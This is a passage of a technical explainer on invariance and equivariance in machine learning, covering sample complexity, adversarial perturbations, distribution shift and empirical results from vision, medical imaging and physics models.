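# Invariance and Generalization under Scarce Data, Distribution Shift and Adversarial Attack

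## What is an invariant model, and why might it matter more under shift and attack?

In machine learning, a model is invariant if its prediction stays the same when its input changes in a specified way. If a classifier outputs "cat" for a photograph, and still outputs "cat" after someone tilts the photograph by ten degrees, it is invariant to that tilt, at least for that photograph. Many changes to an input don't change the right answer. A chair is still the same chair when seen from another side, and a complaint about a late parcel is still a complaint if it contains a typo. A model without built-in invariance has to learn from examples that such changes don't matter, and labelled examples cost money.

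An invariant model should therefore get by with fewer of them. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, Zhu, An and Huang (2021) wrote that the benefit is "especially crucial" when data are scarce, as in some medical tasks, and when a task needs more data than usual. Their examples of the latter were distribution shift, where the data met in use differ from the training data, and adversarial attack, where someone tampers with the input. They added that invariance may reduce accuracy and require extra computation. They made these claims in their introduction, drawing on other people's work; their own experiments used ordinary test images. Zhu (2025) repeated the claim about the benefit almost word for word in a doctoral dissertation, *The Many Faces of Generalization*. The claim is plausible and comes from people who know the field, but it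 needs checking.

### Orbits, invariance and equivariance

Zhu and colleagues call a model h invariant under a set G of changes to its input if h(g(x)) = h(x) for every input x that the data can contain and every change g in G. The orbit of x is the set of all versions of x that the changes in G can produce, so an invariant model gives the same prediction for every input in an orbit.

If G is the set of rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction, the orbit of a cat photograph contains all the copies tilted within that range. If G consists of synonym swaps and small typos, the orbit of the sentence "The film was great" includes "The movie was great" and "The film was graet". An invariant sentiment classifier outputs "positive" for every sentence in that orbit.

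Mathematicians usually reserve "orbit" for groups, which are sets of changes that one can chain together and undo. Rotations by any angle form a group, but crops don't, because the removed part of the picture can't be restored. Zhu and colleagues drop the group requirement for this reason, and their looser sense is more useful here.

Equivariance is more general than invariance. It means that when the input changes, the output changes in a matching way. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025) write this as f(T(x)) = T(f(x)) in their NeurIPS tutorial, *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*. If a model outlines the cat in a photograph, the outline should tilt when the photograph tilts. Similarly, a model that highlights people's names in a sentence should move the highlight when the name moves. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change.

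### How to make a model invariant

Some designers build invariance into the architecture. An ordinary convolutional layer slides one small filter over every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the layer's output. Group convolution extends this to other changes, for instance by also applying the filter at several angles. A pooling step then takes the maximum or average over all positions and angles, which discards where and at what angle a pattern occurred and makes the result invariant. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) notes that networks of this type offer guarantees for the transformations they target. However, the designer must choose those transformations in advance.

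Data augmentation instead trains any network on transformed copies of the training examples, with their labels unchanged. Jegelka and Tahmasebi list its advantage as simplicity and its drawback as that it doesn't guarantee invariance everywhere. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that vision models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew for images unlike the training data. Learned invariance therefore seems to weaken under the shift it is meant to protect against.

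Consistency regularization adds a penalty to the training loss when the predictions on an input x and its changed version g(x) differ. Zhu and colleagues used the usual classification loss plus λ · KL(f(x), f(g(x))), where the KL divergence measures how far apart two lists of class probabilities are and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs no label. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) applies it to the most damaging rotations and shifts instead of random ones. Spatial robustness is the paper's term for keeping predictions correct when an image is rotated or shifted.

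Another option is to leave the trained network unchanged and average over the orbit, which means running the network on every transformed version of the input and taking the mean of the outputs. When the transformations form a group, the result is exactly invariant, because a transformed input has the same orbit as the original. Some orbits are so large that one can average over only a small part of them. Jegelka and Tahmasebi give the example of 50 items in arbitrary order, which have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings.

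Rotating every input to a standard pose before the model receives it, called canonicalization, needs only one run of the model. Sorting is the simplest case. The lists [5, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 5] both become [3, 4, 5], so the model's output cannot depend on the original order. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) places a lightweight canonicalization component in front of an existing model, so that the model receives the kind of data it was trained on. But a small change in the input can make the standard pose jump, and an attacker could search for such jumps. Jegelka and Tahmasebi show a set of points, each with two coordinates, in which raising one coordinate from 3 to 3.01 swaps two points in the sorted order and gives the model a very different input.

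### Accuracy, shift and attack

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test data from the same distribution as the training data. The generalization gap is the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. A model that gets 100% of its training images right and 85% of new ones has a gap of 15 points. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error. If one method gets below 5% error with 1,000 labelled scans and another needs 10,000, the first has the lower sample complexity.

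Distribution shift occurs, with or without harmful intent, when the data a model is used on is distributed differently from its training data, for example when a model trained on daylight photographs has to work at night. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err, usually within a size limit ε, such as "no pixel may change by more than ε". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US government taxonomy of attacks, mentions well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

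The standard way to find such perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the model's loss, θ its parameters and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step α in that direction. If the total change exceeds the size limit, the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed one. After several steps, the attacker has an image that looks like the original but has a much higher loss.

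At each step of adversarial training, the trainer runs the attack on the training examples and then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem, in which the trainer seeks the parameters θ that minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed perturbation δ can cause.

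Robust accuracy is accuracy when an adversary perturbs every test input within the allowed bound. Researchers estimate it by running attacks, but an attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error, so the estimate can be too high. Mądry and colleagues checked how serious this problem was by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

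### Why the prediction's stability counts directly

Suppose every change g in G preserves the label, so the correct answer is the same for g(x) as for x. We can then describe a model with three rates.

- Clean error is the share of unmodified inputs that the model gets wrong.
- The inconsistency rate is the share of inputs whose prediction changes under at least one allowed change.
- Worst-case error is the share of inputs for which the model gets at least one version wrong, counting the original as a version.

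Now take an input that counts towards the worst-case error. Some version of it gets a wrong prediction. Either the prediction on the original was already wrong, in which case the input belongs to the clean error, or it was right and the prediction moved, in which case the input belongs to the inconsistency rate. There is no other possibility, so

worst-case error ≤ clean error + inconsistency rate.

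If a model has a clean error of 5% and an inconsistency rate of 30%, its worst-case error is at most 35%. Halving the inconsistency rate lowers that bound to 20%, while halving the clean error, which may be hard for a model this accurate, lowers it to 32.5%.

These statements concern an upper bound, which can fall without the error itself falling. But the error also has a lower bound. If a model gives different predictions for two versions of an input that have the same correct answer, at least one prediction is wrong, so worst-case error is at least the inconsistency rate. In the example, worst-case error is between 30% and 35%. Halving the inconsistency rate reduces it to at most 20%, whereas halving the clean error still leaves it at 30% or more.

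Real models can be far less stable than the one in the example. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained a network without augmentation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 88.5% on clean test images, but 15.3% when each image was rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees and only its worst result counted. The errors are 11.5% and 84.7%, so by the inequality the inconsistency rate, which clean accuracy does not measure, must be at least 73.2%.

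The same reasoning works for random changes if we use the average error instead of the worst case. Zhu uses it in this form, and the dissertation reports figures we can check it with. A CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training had 89.0% accuracy on unmodified images, and its prediction stayed the same under a random mix of transformations 82.5% of the time. The error on transformed images is therefore at most 11.0 + 17.5 = 28.5%, and the actual error was 20.9%. The bound is higher than the actual error because it double-counts images that the model already had wrong and whose prediction also changed. Some of those new predictions may have been correct.

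The relation becomes exact if we count only the prediction changes that cause errors. For two classes and small perturbations, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that robust error equals clean error plus "boundary error", the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. *LieAugmenter* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for distribution shift. If the same transformation is applied to all the test data, the average loss is at most the original loss plus a constant times the model's average departure from equivariance under that transformation.

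The inequality gives a different reason to expect what Zhu and colleagues claimed. They argued that shift and attack make a task need more data, so anything that saves data becomes more useful. The inequality does not involve a training set. When inputs change in use, the inconsistency rate matters in its own right. Without such a change, only the clean error matters, even if data are scarce, so a hospital with 200 scans and no shift gains from invariance only if invariance lowers that error.

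Most importantly, the argument requires that the changes preserve the label. A model that still outputs "6" after someone turns the digit upside down is consistent but wrong. The inconsistency rate must also be measured on the changes that occur in use, because stability under rotation does not ensure stability under blur. A low rate does not by itself show that a model is accurate, since a model that outputs "cat" for every image has an inconsistency rate of zero.

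### Transformations, perturbations and environments

Researchers use the word "invariance" for three properties, and evidence about one of them often gets cited for another.

Invariance to transformations concerns changes that someone can list, such as rotations, crops or swapped synonyms. These changes can be large. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees alters nearly every pixel, even though a single number, the angle, describes the whole change.

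Invariance to small perturbations concerns changes that are tiny but can go in any direction. An attacker can adjust each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image independently. The inequality applies to these perturbations as it does to rotations, but each set of changes has its own inconsistency rate. A low rate for rotations does not imply a low rate for perturbations, so a network built to be invariant to rotations may have no protection against PGD.

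Models can also be invariant across environments, where an environment is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital with its own scanners and patients. The aim is a model that relies only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, such as the shape of a tumour, and not on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Two hospitals have different patients, not transformed copies of the same inputs, so there is no pair x and g(x) to compare and no inconsistency rate to measure. The inequality therefore does not apply, and the argument for this kind of invariance has to rest on how such models perform in environments that were absent from training.

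## How much does invariance help when training data are scarce?

Without distribution shift or attack, invariance is useful only if it lowers clean error. There is good reason to expect that it does, because if a model has to give the same prediction for every version of an input, one labelled example settles its prediction for the whole orbit, and the same training data cover more inputs. Whether invariance helps more when there are fewer data depends on how one measures the help.

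### How one example can stand for many

Cells under a microscope have no natural upright position. An ordinary classifier that has learned from one labelled cell may still misclassify that cell after a quarter turn, so it may need examples at all four angles. A model that is invariant to quarter turns gives all four versions the same prediction, so it needs an example at only one angle.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved a precise version of this. Kernel regression predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to each training input. They assumed that the true function is smooth and exactly invariant, and showed that the best achievable error, beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks in proportion to

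( σ² · vol(M/G) / n )^( s / (s + d/2) )

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and s is the smoothness of the true function, roughly how many derivatives it has. M is the input space. M/G is the space formed by merging each orbit into a single point, vol(M/G) is its volume, and d is its dimension.

If G is a finite group, merging the orbits divides the volume by the number of transformations |G|, which has the same effect on the formula as multiplying n by |G|. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 possible shifts if pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, so in theory each image is as useful as 1,024 images. For a list of ten items whose order doesn't matter, the factor is 10!, or about 3.6 million.

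Invariance to a continuous group can also lower the dimension d, which makes the error fall faster as data accumulate. A cloud of five points in three-dimensional space has 15 coordinates, and invariance to moving and rotating the whole cloud removes six of them. With s = 10, the exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.69, so halving the error takes 2.7 times as many examples instead of 3.4 times. For a cloud of 1,000 points, the dimension drops only from 3,000 to 2,994, so the exponent barely changes.

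These results are for kernels. Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider them relevant to neural networks because some networks behave like kernels in certain regimes, but the results do not justify expecting a factor of 1,024 on real photographs. Even in kernel theory, the gain can depend on the amount of data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), the effective gain grows with the number of examples and approaches |G| only in the limit, so by that measure invariance helps least when data are scarcest.

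Suppose the error of an ordinary model falls as c · n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and c and β are constants, and invariance makes each example worth a constant k examples. The invariant model's error is then c · (kn)^(−β), which is k^(−β) times the ordinary error at every n. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, invariance always halves the error, for example from 40% to 20% when data are scarce and from 4% to 2% when they are plentiful. The benefit of invariance in this example is ten times as large with scarce data when measured in percentage points, but the same in both cases when measured as the share of errors removed.

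Many other theoretical results only lower an upper bound on the error, which doesn't prove that the error itself is lower. Zhu and colleagues credit Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, with the first proof of a strict improvement, for linear models that one makes invariant by averaging over the orbit. For squared error, the reason such averaging helps is short. Write the original model as f = f̄ + r, where f̄ is its average over each orbit and r is the remainder, which averages to zero over each orbit. If the true function f* is invariant and all versions of an input are equally likely, then

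E(f − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(r²)

where E is the average over inputs. The cross term vanishes because f̄ − f* is constant along each orbit while r averages to zero there. Averaging therefore removes E(r²) from the error, which is a strict gain unless the model was already invariant. The weak point is the assumption that all versions are equally likely. Upside-down cars are rare in photographs, and a model can be very inconsistent on them without losing any clean accuracy.

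### Covering a dataset with fewer images

Kernel theory describes the space of all possible inputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues study how much of a given training set the transformations can recreate from a subset of it. If the set has 1,000 photographs, showing 100 chairs from ten angles each, and G contains every change of viewpoint, one photograph of each chair is enough to recreate the other 900. They call a subset that can recreate the rest a sample cover, and the size of the smallest one is the sample covering number N.

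They connect N to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit noise. One gives every training input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the model in the class whose outputs agree best with those labels, and averages the agreement over many random labellings. If even the best model agrees poorly with noise, the class has little capacity to memorise, and standard theorems then guarantee a small generalization gap. For models that are invariant under G and whose outputs lie between −B and B, Zhu and colleagues proved that

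Rademacher complexity ≤ 24B · √(N/n)

where n is again the number of training examples. The square root is small if a few examples can recreate all the others.

The constant 24 makes this a weak bound in practice. A model whose outputs never exceed B can't have a complexity above B, so the inequality improves on this limit only if N is less than n/576. In the chair example, N/n is one tenth and the bound is 7.6B, which is useless. For the bound to be useful on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, at most 86 images would have to recreate all the rest.

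Rotations do not improve the bound for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues point out that no two images in the dataset are rotated versions of each other. Every image therefore has to be in the cover, so N equals n and the bound is 24B, the same as with no transformations.

They fix this by assuming that the model is smooth. A model is κ-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance ε changes the output by at most κε. Two photographs then only have to be approximate rotated copies of each other. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest path between them, not counting movement along the orbit of any training image. A cover at resolution ε is a subset of the training images such that every training image is within ε of some member. An invariant κ-Lipschitz model's outputs on an image and that member differ by at most κε. The bound can therefore use the smaller covering number at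 resolution ε, but it gains a term of 4κε · √(1 − N/n). A coarser resolution needs fewer images in the cover but makes this term larger.

Zhu and colleagues used the covering number to rank transformations before training, a more modest use that they could test, and did not calculate the bound for a real network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at the coarsest resolution they tabulate, the estimated cover needed 954 images without any transformation, 946 with horizontal flips, 909 with rotations and 863 with crops. Test accuracy followed the same order, with crops best. The drop from 954 to 863 seems far too small to explain the measured gains, so the theory's success is in predicting the order of the transformations.

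Even the ranking of transformations by cover size needed a correction. Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation shrank the cover to 372 images, but raised accuracy on the full dataset only from 85.43% to 85.82%. Darkening pictures brings them all closer together, even those from different classes, so separating the classes requires a larger κ. After Zhu and colleagues adjusted for the distance between classes, colour changes scored 963 and crops 909.

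### What data augmentation leaves unused

Most practitioners get invariance from data augmentation. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) concludes that training on transformed copies of the data does not make the best possible use of a known invariance, even when it helps a great deal.

Their analysis relies on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible combination, using two labels. The number of training examples a method needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For example, 12 rotations of each of 50 upright photographs make 600 images. A flexible network can label these in any combination, so its VC dimension on them is 600, or 50 if we count only one image from each orbit. Shao and colleagues proved that the number of examples data augmentation needs depends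 on the smaller count, provided some model in the class also labels all the rotated images correctly. They also proved that an algorithm with no information about the transformations can need a number that depends on the larger count.

A toy problem shows what augmentation misses. Its inputs are the integers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, and flipping the sign preserves the label. Every model in the class labels exactly three of the positive numbers "1" and everything else "0". The optimal algorithm needs no training data here because it can use the sign flip. For example, every model labels −4 "0", so 4 must be "0" too. Augmentation still has to choose one of the models, and with few examples it will probably choose one that wrongly labels some unseen numbers "1". In larger versions of the problem, the number of examples that augmentation needs grows without limit, while the optimal algorithm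 still needs none. This is because augmentation uses only the orbits of the training examples, while the optimal algorithm also uses the orbit of each test input.

Augmentation can even increase the number of examples needed. Suppose all photographs of land birds have land in the background, all photographs of water birds have water, and there are only two models to choose from. One predicts "water bird" when it detects water, and the other does the reverse. A single labelled photograph is enough to choose correctly. If we add copies with the backgrounds swapped, each bird appears once on land and once on water with the same label, so both models are right on exactly half of the augmented data. Shao and colleagues show that an algorithm that can't tell the originals from the copies then needs more and more examples as the number of distinct photographs grows.

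The bird example depends on a class of models that contains no accurate invariant model. A modern image network can represent the shape of a bird, so this limitation affects it less. But the example shows that how much data invariance saves depends on both the transformations and the model, and the same is true in experiments.

### CIFAR-10 and ShapeNet at three sample sizes

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on rendered images from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models of objects such as sofas, lamps and cars. For each dataset, they trained on 100 images per class, 1,000 per class and all available images. They trained each network with one kind of augmentation and tested it on unmodified images. Crops helped most on CIFAR-10, and changes of 3D viewpoint helped most on ShapeNet. The last two columns below are calculated from the networks'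 accuracies.

| Dataset and transformation | Images per class | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crops | 100 | 41.05% | 50.47% | 9.42 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, crops | 1,000 | 68.62% | 81.84% | 13.22 | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, crops | all (5,000) | 85.43% | 92.52% | 7.09 | 49% |
| ShapeNet, 3D views | 100 | 67.75% | 78.13% | 10.38 | 32% |
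| ShapeNet, 3D views | 1,000 | 83.33% | 88.79% | 5.46 | 33% |
| ShapeNet, 3D views | all (about 3,100) | 91.81% | 94.38% | 2.57 | 31% |

On ShapeNet, invariance removes about a third of errors at every dataset size, as would happen if invariance multiplied the data by a constant factor. The gain in percentage points is four times as large with 100 images per class as with the full dataset, which on its own would strongly support the idea that invariance is worth more when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, the gain in percentage points is largest at intermediate dataset sizes, while the share of errors removed triples as data increase. Measured by that share, invariance to crops is worth more when data are plentiful.

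The other transformations show the same split between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the share of errors removed also grows with the size of the training set for flips (5%, 21%, 29%) and rotations (10%, 24%, 31%). On ShapeNet, it shrinks for crops (22%, 17%, 10%), as do the small benefits of flips and rotations. Scarcity therefore raises the value of crop invariance on ShapeNet by both measures, while on CIFAR-10 it lowers that value only by the share of errors removed. One possible reason is that with 100 images per class, most CIFAR-10 errors come from having seen too few kinds of cat or ship, and shifting the same images within the frame doesn't add new kinds.

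If the ordinary network's error follows a power law between the measured training-set sizes, it would need about 190 CIFAR-10 images per class to match 100 with crops, and about 3,100 to match 1,000. For 3D views on ShapeNet, it would need about 390 to match 100 and about 1,900 to match 1,000. As the training set grows, the multiplier therefore rises from 1.9 to 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and falls from 3.9 to 1.9 on ShapeNet. These are rough interpolations, but all the multipliers are far below the number of transformations. The crops, for example, can place an image in 81 positions. A convolutional network already handles shifts fairly well without augmentation, which must account for part of the difference.

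The ShapeNet result also overstates how much invariance helps when data are scarce, because the augmented network learned from pictures that the ordinary network never received. Zhu and colleagues changed the viewpoint by using 24 ready-made renderings of each object, whereas a crop only rearranges pixels already in the image. A hospital can't produce a new viewing angle from a single X-ray. The accuracies may also all be slightly too high, because Zhu and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its test accuracy. With 100 images per class on ShapeNet, the reported uncertainty is between one and two points, which is enough to cast doubt on the smaller differences but not on the ten-point gain.

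Crops lowered accuracy instead of raising it when Zhu and colleagues repeated the ShapeNet experiment with a plain network of two hidden layers and no convolutions. Accuracy fell from 64.25% to 54.56% with 100 images per class, from 77.50% to 69.60% with 1,000, and from 86.67% to 83.55% with all of them, so the loss was largest where data were scarcest. The generalization gap at 100 images per class went from 20.88 points to −4.00, which means the network did better on the test images than on its training images. The gap shrank because the network could no longer fit its training data, probably, as they suggest, because it had too little capacity. A smaller gap therefore did not mean better test accuracy. Even 3D views, which gave ResNet18 ten points, gave this network only half a point at 100 images per class.

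### Tumour segmentation from a few scans

Zhu and colleagues gave medicine as their example of scarce data. In *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data*, Wimmer, Golkov and colleagues (2023) tested a built-in symmetry on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans. Tumours vary in size, and scanners vary in resolution. Their network applies each filter at four sizes, from 100% down to about 73%, so a pattern it learns at one size carries over to the others. The network is equivariant to scale rather than invariant, because the outline of a tumour should grow with the tumour.

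Wimmer and colleagues had 369 scans and trained on up to 250 of them. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 if the predicted and true outlines don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. When they trained both networks on randomly rescaled scans, the scale-equivariant network scored 0.876 on unscaled test scans and an ordinary network of the same general design scored 0.846. The scale-equivariant network therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the ordinary network's score and a perfect one. With only 10 or 15 training scans, they report that their network performed up to three times better. If that means a Dice score three times as high, the gain in Dice score was almost certainly larger than with the full data. The share of the gap closed was also larger, unless the ordinary network scored below about 0.09.

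This is probably the clearest case here of scarcity raising the value of a symmetry, but some of the advantage may come from having fewer channels. The ordinary network had four times as many in every block, and a larger network can overfit more easily when it has ten scans to learn from. Wimmer and colleagues tuned the size of each network separately, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. But we can't tell from it how much of the gain at ten scans is due to scale equivariance and how much to the smaller number of channels.

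### Do more data and larger models remove the advantage?

A common view is that built-in symmetry substitutes for data and is useful only until there are enough examples to learn the symmetry from. Researchers can test this on physics problems, where the symmetries are exact and simulators can generate as many examples as needed. Most models for these problems are equivariant, because they predict positions or forces that should rotate with the input.

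Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space, varying the amount of training data by a factor of 100,000 while keeping the computation fixed. With little data, the equivariant model was far better. But augmenting the standard transformer's training data with randomly rotated and shifted copies made it just as data-efficient, provided it passed over the data thousands of times.

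The equivariant model kept a different advantage. With practically unlimited data, where augmentation makes no difference, it reached about half the loss of the standard transformer for the same amount of computation. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the lowest achievable loss as a function of the training computation C, counted in arithmetic operations:

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

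According to these curves, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant model's at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. The advantage may therefore be shrinking slowly, but the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so it may just as well be constant. Counting operations also favours the equivariant model, because its many small steps use the hardware poorly. Two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time.

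Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in rotational symmetry grows with the amount of data. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, using up to 34 million molecular structures. The networks ranged from one with no built-in rotational symmetry to eSEN, which is equivariant and represents directions in great geometric detail. When data are the limiting factor, the error falls as D^(−β), where D is the amount of data. They measured β = 0.31 for the network without symmetry and 0.75 for eSEN, with the other two in between. Ten times as much data therefore halves the error of the first network and cuts that of eSEN to less than a fifth. The pattern was the same for computation, whether they measured it in operations or in hours of processor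 time.

They also trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the network that lacked symmetry overfitted. With augmentation, it improved at the same rate as on fresh data, but eSEN's advantage still grew as computation increased. This result may be compatible with the one on colliding objects, although the two seem to contradict each other.

One per cent of the dataset is still about 340,000 structures, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report that overfitting was negligible at that size once they used augmentation. Their augmented network was limited by computation rather than data, and Brehmer and colleagues also found that the equivariant model performed better under that limit. The two studies agree on the effect of training length. For colliding objects, the exponent for the number of training tokens was 0.38 for the standard transformer and 0.73 for the equivariant one,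 close to the values for force fields. But the studies disagree about model size. Equivariant force fields also gained more from added parameters, whereas for colliding objects the standard transformer gained more, which cancelled the equivariant transformer's advantage from longer training.

Symmetry alone may not explain the steeper curves for force fields. The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, and eSEN improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it represent directions in finer detail, even though the coarser version was already equivariant. They also note that existing theory doesn't account for such a large change. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates and rotations remove only three, so the reduction in dimension that helps a cloud of five points should be negligible here. However, penalizing the network without built-in symmetry for breaking the symmetry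 didn't change how fast it improved with computation.

In particle physics, models are trained to classify what kind of particle started a jet, a narrow spray of particles produced in a collision. These problems have Lorentz symmetry, which covers rotations and changes in the observer's velocity, but with real detectors the symmetry is only approximate. According to *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations* (2025), a series of Lorentz-equivariant networks did best on small datasets, but only fully equivariant transformers brought significant improvements on large ones. Symmetry may therefore have seemed to stop mattering with enough data partly because older equivariant designs scaled badly.

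Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, trained taggers of very different sizes on three datasets of around 100 million jets each, then estimated the loss that an arbitrarily large network would reach on the same data. For top-quark jets, the loss was 0.2335 for a standard transformer and 0.2196 for the best equivariant one. For a dataset with ten classes of jet, the losses were 0.4030 and 0.3706. Even 100 million examples did not make the symmetry redundant on these two tasks, and making the standard transformer larger would not let it catch up. On the third task, the symmetry made almost no difference, with losses of 0.4203 and 0.4198. Geometry matters little there because the task depends mostly on measurements of particle tracks, which the networks treat as plain numbers. The study kept the size of each dataset fixed, so it doesn't show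 what would happen with a billion jets.

Their comparison on a smaller dataset of 1.2 million jets is closer to the scarce-data case. With both transformers set to keep 30% of the top-quark jets, the one with only partial Lorentz symmetry wrongly accepted one in 1,602 ordinary jets, and the fully equivariant one accepted one in 2,240, which is 40% better. After pre-training on 100 million other jets, the figures were one in 2,766 and one in 2,894, a 5% difference that is within the measurement uncertainty. Pre-training on a large related dataset therefore removed most of the advantage of full symmetry, and the partly symmetric model with pre-training did better than the fully symmetric one without it.

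## What does invariance buy when the test data are transformed versions of the training data?

Extra training examples can substitute for invariance only if they resemble the test inputs. A million upright photographs can make an ordinary network excellent at recognizing upright cats, but they don't show what it should output for a tilted one. Suppose the test images are like the training images except that each has been rotated, which moves it along its orbit.

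An exactly invariant model makes as many errors on the rotated images as on the upright ones, provided that rotation preserves the labels. For any input x and any change g in G, the prediction and the correct label are then the same for g(x) as for x. The model is therefore wrong on g(x) exactly when it is wrong on x, and averaging over all inputs gives

error on transformed data = error on original data.

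This holds even if every image gets a different rotation. If the model has 5% error on upright images, it has 5% error on any mixture of rotated versions of them. Its inconsistency rate is zero, so its worst-case error equals its clean error.

If more upright training images lower an invariant model's error on upright test images, they lower its error on tilted ones equally. This need not hold for an ordinary model. Two ordinary networks can agree on every upright photograph and disagree on every tilted one, so upright photographs alone can't show which network is better on tilted ones. More upright images may still help a little, because real networks don't behave arbitrarily outside their training data, but this isn't guaranteed. By contrast, when the only problem is scarce data, collecting more data of the same kind eventually solves it.

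The shift also changes which inconsistencies matter. Misclassifying upside-down cars barely lowers clean accuracy, but it lowers accuracy much more when the test set is full of them.

The result assumes that the model is exactly invariant and that the transformations preserve labels. Rotating a digital image by most angles, such as 10 degrees, requires estimating new pixel values, so a model that takes pixels as input is only approximately invariant to these rotations. Rotation also doesn't preserve labels when orientation distinguishes the classes, as it does for the digits 6 and 9.

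### Training on a quarter of the orientations

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proved a matching result for world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. An encoder E turns the state s of the scene into a list of numbers. A predictor then takes this list and the action a, and outputs the list it expects for the next state s′. If F(s, a) stands for both steps together, the error is

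Σ ‖F(s, a) − E(s′)‖² / Σ ‖E(s′) − E(s)‖²

where the sums run over the test examples. An error of 1 is as bad as predicting that nothing will change.

The proposition assumes that the encoder is exactly equivariant, so that rotating the scene by g multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix ρ(g). It also assumes that this matrix preserves lengths, and that the predictor's output rotates by the same matrix when its inputs rotate. Rotating a test example then leaves its term in the upper sum unchanged:

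‖ρ(g)F(s, a) − ρ(g)E(s′)‖² = ‖ρ(g)(F(s, a) − E(s′))‖² = ‖F(s, a) − E(s′)‖²

The same step works for the lower sum, so the error is identical at every orientation, even before training. The rotated example must also be something that could really happen, so the world itself must have the symmetry.

Wang trained an equivariant model and ordinary networks on a 90-degree range of orientations, then tested them on held-out examples rotated to other orientations. In the two-dimensional task, a simulated robot pushes a block across a flat surface. In the three-dimensional task, a cloud of points moves and turns. The ordinary networks had 4.5 and 7.4 times as many parameters as the equivariant model and were trained without augmentation. In both tasks, the equivariant model's error at the worst unfamiliar orientation was 1.00 times its error at familiar orientations. For the ordinary networks, the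 median ratio over five training runs was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three.

As Wang points out, the 1.00 is mainly a check that the code is correct, because the proposition guarantees it. The proposition doesn't settle whether ordinary networks fail, but in the experiment they did. The 12.7 is harder to interpret, because in the run that Wang tabulates, the ordinary network's error was already 1.14 at familiar orientations, which is worse than predicting no change. When the models received the exact positions instead of a learned encoding, the ordinary network's error was only 0.017 at familiar orientations, but it still grew 16-fold at unfamiliar ones.

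Wang also used 40 recorded episodes from DROID, a collection of real robot-arm movements. The arm nearly always points down in these recordings, so other orientations are unfamiliar. Over random rotations, the equivariant model's ratio was 1.000, against 11.4 for an ordinary network 4.5 times its size, though their errors at the original orientations were nearly equal (0.003 and 0.004). However, Wang calculated the rotated test data from the recordings. The check therefore covers the geometry of the recorded movements but not how a real arm would behave in a new position, such as sideways, where gravity would load it differently.

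The three-dimensional task provides the clearest evidence on whether more data of the same kind can help. The number of training interactions varied, but all the networks received the same number of training updates.

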